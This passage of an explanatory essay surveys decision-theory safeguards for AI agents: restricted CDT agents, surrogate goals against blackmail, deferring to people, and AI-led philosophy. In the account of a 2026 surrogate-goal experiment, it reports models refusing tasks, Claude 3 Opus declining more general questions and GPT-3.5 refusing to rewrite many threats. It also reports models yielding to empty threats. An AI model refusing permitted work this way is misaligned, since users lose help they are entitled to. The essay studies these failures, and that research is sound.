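Yudkowsky told Cohen that a CDT agent might be acceptable if it had only a limited job, such as stopping the next AI from destroying the world. Each limit he proposed protects against particular failures:

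- An agent that thinks only about things nearby in space and time won't consider trades with distant agents or threats from them.
- An agent that ignores improbable possibilities won't obey imagined simulators.
- An agent that can't freely modify itself won't turn into Son-of-CDT or remove its other limits.
- An agent that isn't superhuman in every field is less likely to get into contests of prediction with other minds.

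None of this protects the agent from a nearby blackmailer. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the virus is nearby and certain to go off within a day unless the agent pays. The developers could forbid the agent to pay, but they would be manually overriding CDT, and the ban would prevent the threat only if the blackmailer expected the agent to obey it.

The job might also be hard to keep small. Stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI would probably bring the agent into conflict with companies and governments, which could study it and would have reason to threaten it. Developers now mostly build general-purpose agents, so an AI with these limits would have to compete with others that lack them.

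Yudkowsky meant the limits to be temporary. He thought CDT was unsuitable for more ambitious projects, such as *coherent extrapolated volition*, his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He advised against trying anything like that with the first powerful AI. His plan therefore gives people more time to find a better decision procedure, which they still need before removing the limits.

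### Giving threateners a harmless target

Surrogate goals reduce the damage from threats without changing how often the agent gives in. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. Suppose Alice threatens to run negative advertisements against Bob, and Bob has an AI agent handle the threat. Bob tells the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as he would about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would harm Bob less if she did it.

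Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, leaving the market would cost him $600, and his agent gives in half the time.

| Alice threatens to | Alice's result | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | Gets the market half the time, wastes $100 half the time | 0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $800 |
| Burn money | Gets the market half the time, wastes $100 half the time | 0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $0 = $300 |

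Alice does equally well with or without the change, so she has no reason to resist it, and Bob doesn't have to work out which of them would back down first. If he instead committed his agent to refusing every threat, Alice might make a commitment of her own.

Alice does equally well either way, so she may still threaten to run the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to that threat. But if Alice never notices the surrogate goal, his agent will then respond to real threats in a way he might not want. The arrangement also depends on Alice believing that the agent really cares about burnt money.

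In a paper from April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models surrogate goals, though they used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn its own money. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it would normally give in to the threat to spread rumours.

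They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Extra training (*fine-tuning*) on example responses teaches the model to treat both threats alike.
3. Separate requests to the model handle three steps. The model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten text.
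4. The fourth method is the same as the third, but with extra training for the rewriting step.

In the third and fourth methods, the model doesn't see the surrogate threat when it makes its final decision, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money wouldn't harm Bob.

To check for side effects, the researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which a model could stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. In these situations, a model with a surrogate goal should behave as it did before it had the goal, and should not, for example, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes.

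| Method | Treats both threats alike | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Poorly | More than 10% |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poorly | Slightly more than 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Nearly as well | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step methods had little or no effect on those scores. The three-step methods therefore look best overall. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that it produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

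In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this before they could test surrogate goals.

The three-step methods also partly address the worry that a surrogate goal gives an AI incorrect values. The goal affects only the model's responses to threats, so the model doesn't need a general preference for less money being burnt. But the experiment tested only the target's behaviour, with no AI in Alice's role to choose which threat to make, so nobody yet knows whether threateners would accept the substitute. The models' only options were to give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could also answer negative advertisements with positive ones, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

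Surrogate goals would help most against a small demand backed by a terrible threat, which is where a better decision procedure helps least. They don't help an EDT agent that pays because paying would be good news about a scandal, since nobody is threatening it. They also don't stop someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake.

### Asking people

An AI could leave questions about decision theory to people. In the 2026 discussion about whether decision theories converge, the participant who compared the theories to values suggested making AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would try not to act in ways that depend on a decision theory people might reject after reflection, and would help people work out their views. It could still design drugs and write software, since the main theories agree about most choices, but it would hold off on acausal trades and permanent commitments.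 This is a good safeguard against irreversible errors if waiting is safe.

An AI that defers to people would have to recognise which choices to refer to them. The letter in Evidential Blackmail could look like an ordinary financial matter, and an EDT agent might see nothing controversial about paying. A blackmailer could also still exploit an AI that defers. If the AI asks its operators what to do about a virus that will go off within a day, the blackmailer only has to predict the operators, who may well pay. The operators would do better to settle the policy in advance, but they would need to know which policy is right, and philosophers still disagree even about Newcomb's problem.

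A more ambitious remedy, which Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, would have the AI work out what people would want if they had more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein consider this as a fallback in case decision theory proves too hard to finish. They doubt that it avoids the problem, because people would first have to trust how the AI reaches its answer. Developers who settled for causal decision theory as a starting point would still have to specify what counts as the agent's action and as an observation. Soares and Fallenstein think the focus of research might change, but that people would still need to study decision theory.

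Their doubt seems stronger for an agent built around an explicit formula than for a language model, which can research a question and report both sides without following any formal decision theory. But the model's judgement could still be poor, and developers could accidentally change that judgement, as the experiment with Kimi K2.6 suggests.

### Having the AI do the philosophy

Wei Dai hopes that an AI could settle decision theory for itself, partly because he distrusts every existing theory. Any theory people come up with might have a flaw that others could exploit, perhaps in how quickly or cleverly it makes commitments. He would therefore rather spend superhuman amounts of computing on finding and fixing such flaws than on following any particular theory, at least until that philosophical work shows that it is time to act.

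In 2012, Yudkowsky objected to relying on an AI for philosophical answers that its builders couldn't find. He asked readers to imagine someone announcing a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time. In his view, the difficulty is finding the right procedure, and anyone who had it could probably get the answer with relatively little computing.

Dai shares the worry about bad philosophy, but Yudkowsky's alternative of having people find the answer first hasn't gone well. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai recalls that he and others made some progress on decision theory but found a full solution very hard. He then asked where decision theories come from, which led him to *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. He was making little progress on that alone, and wondered why almost nobody else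 was interested in making AIs philosophically competent.

Yudkowsky was criticising people who would have to write a philosophical procedure into a program. Language models have changed this dispute because they can acquire some ability to argue by training on human writing, even if nobody can say what that ability consists of. His objection still applies to checking their answers. On the Conceptual Reasoning Index, even the best models are still worse than experts at judging arguments.

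Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai in June 2026 about whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Another Forethought episode covers whether people could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than they are, and the possibility that people will reject moral conclusions that look weird and so lock in something mediocre. This risk is especially high in decision theory. Refusing to pay a blackmailer who has already released the virus looks weird, as many bad ideas do, so people could mistake it for one.

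Others are more hopeful. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), agrees that the biggest difficulty is that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions, but still sees reasons to think AIs could be good at philosophy. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AIs to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. He doesn't think this means building AIs that people would trust to rule the universe.

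*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It coordinates AI tasks that find sources, build arguments and look for objections. For each argument, it records the premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, and later work can challenge either one. It uses the proof checker Lean on formalized arguments. Records like these would make an AI's philosophy much easier to inspect. But Lean can only establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, and people on both sides of Newcomb's problem already have valid arguments but disagree about the premises.

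Dai has become pessimistic about solving such problems in time. He lists several risks from AI other than takeover, such as manipulation by very persuasive AIs, which people may be unable to resist without solving metaphilosophy. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says people probably can't reduce every one of these risks to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. A critic worries that people could use an impossibly high standard, such as certainty about every philosophical question, to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause.

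### What the first AI has to get right

DiGiovanni explains why simply handing these questions to an AI might not work. He calls a concept a *wisdom concept* if people's views on it help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake and nobody can clearly verify which views are correct. Examples include decision theory, what makes a belief rational, and how an agent should allow for possibilities it hasn't thought of.

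He illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue between two copies of an aligned AI that excels at everything people can test. The copies are considering whether to trade with distant agents, and one estimates a 0.213 probability that certain agents decide as it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that estimate. The first replies that the principles have worked well in the past, but the second points out that those same principles define what counts as working well. Asking more copies to think about it doesn't help. Finally they decide to consult their developers' old views and idealise them, but one copy then asks what "idealise" means.

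The first AIs that people rely on will start with some attitude to such questions, and it will shape later AIs. An AI could be helpful, be excellent at mathematics and have no wish to seize power, and still have attitudes that people would reject after careful thought, so its good behaviour elsewhere isn't much evidence of whether those attitudes are sound. DiGiovanni concludes that leaving all the thinking to AIs could be "garbage in, garbage out". Leaving it to a large group of people is also risky, because the result may depend on who takes part and how competition changes their views. He therefore wants people to do some of the thinking beforehand, though he doesn't say how much.

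One proposal for a better starting point is *open-minded updatelessness*. It lets an agent revise its original plan when the agent improves its idea of what "best in advance" means, for example by thinking of a new hypothesis or finding a better way to choose its prior. An ordinary updateless agent sticks to its original plan even if it made that plan without knowing about some important possibility.

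In DiGiovanni's example, Alice is about to bargain with Bob and fears a destructive conflict, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She hasn't thought of Yudkowsky's policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time, which she would have preferred. If her commitment is closed-minded, she has to accept an offer of 21% even if she learns about Yudkowsky's policy a minute after committing, whereas an open-minded commitment would let her switch to it.

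Specifying which revisions to allow is difficult. DiGiovanni suggests allowing any that a "maximally wise" version of the agent would endorse, but the agent needs some definition of wisdom. Suppose an AI defines it using its current hypotheses and its current way of choosing priors. If it later decides that good reasoning doesn't involve priors, its old definition still requires it to use them. Competition might also push an agent into permanent commitments before it has found a better definition.

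An open-minded agent should respond to new ideas without giving way just because a rival has made a tough demand. This distinction is harder to draw in bargaining, where the agent sometimes learns of an idea through the demand itself. If Bob offers 21% and explains a theory of fairness that Alice has never considered, she has to decide whether the theory has improved her judgment or she is merely giving in.
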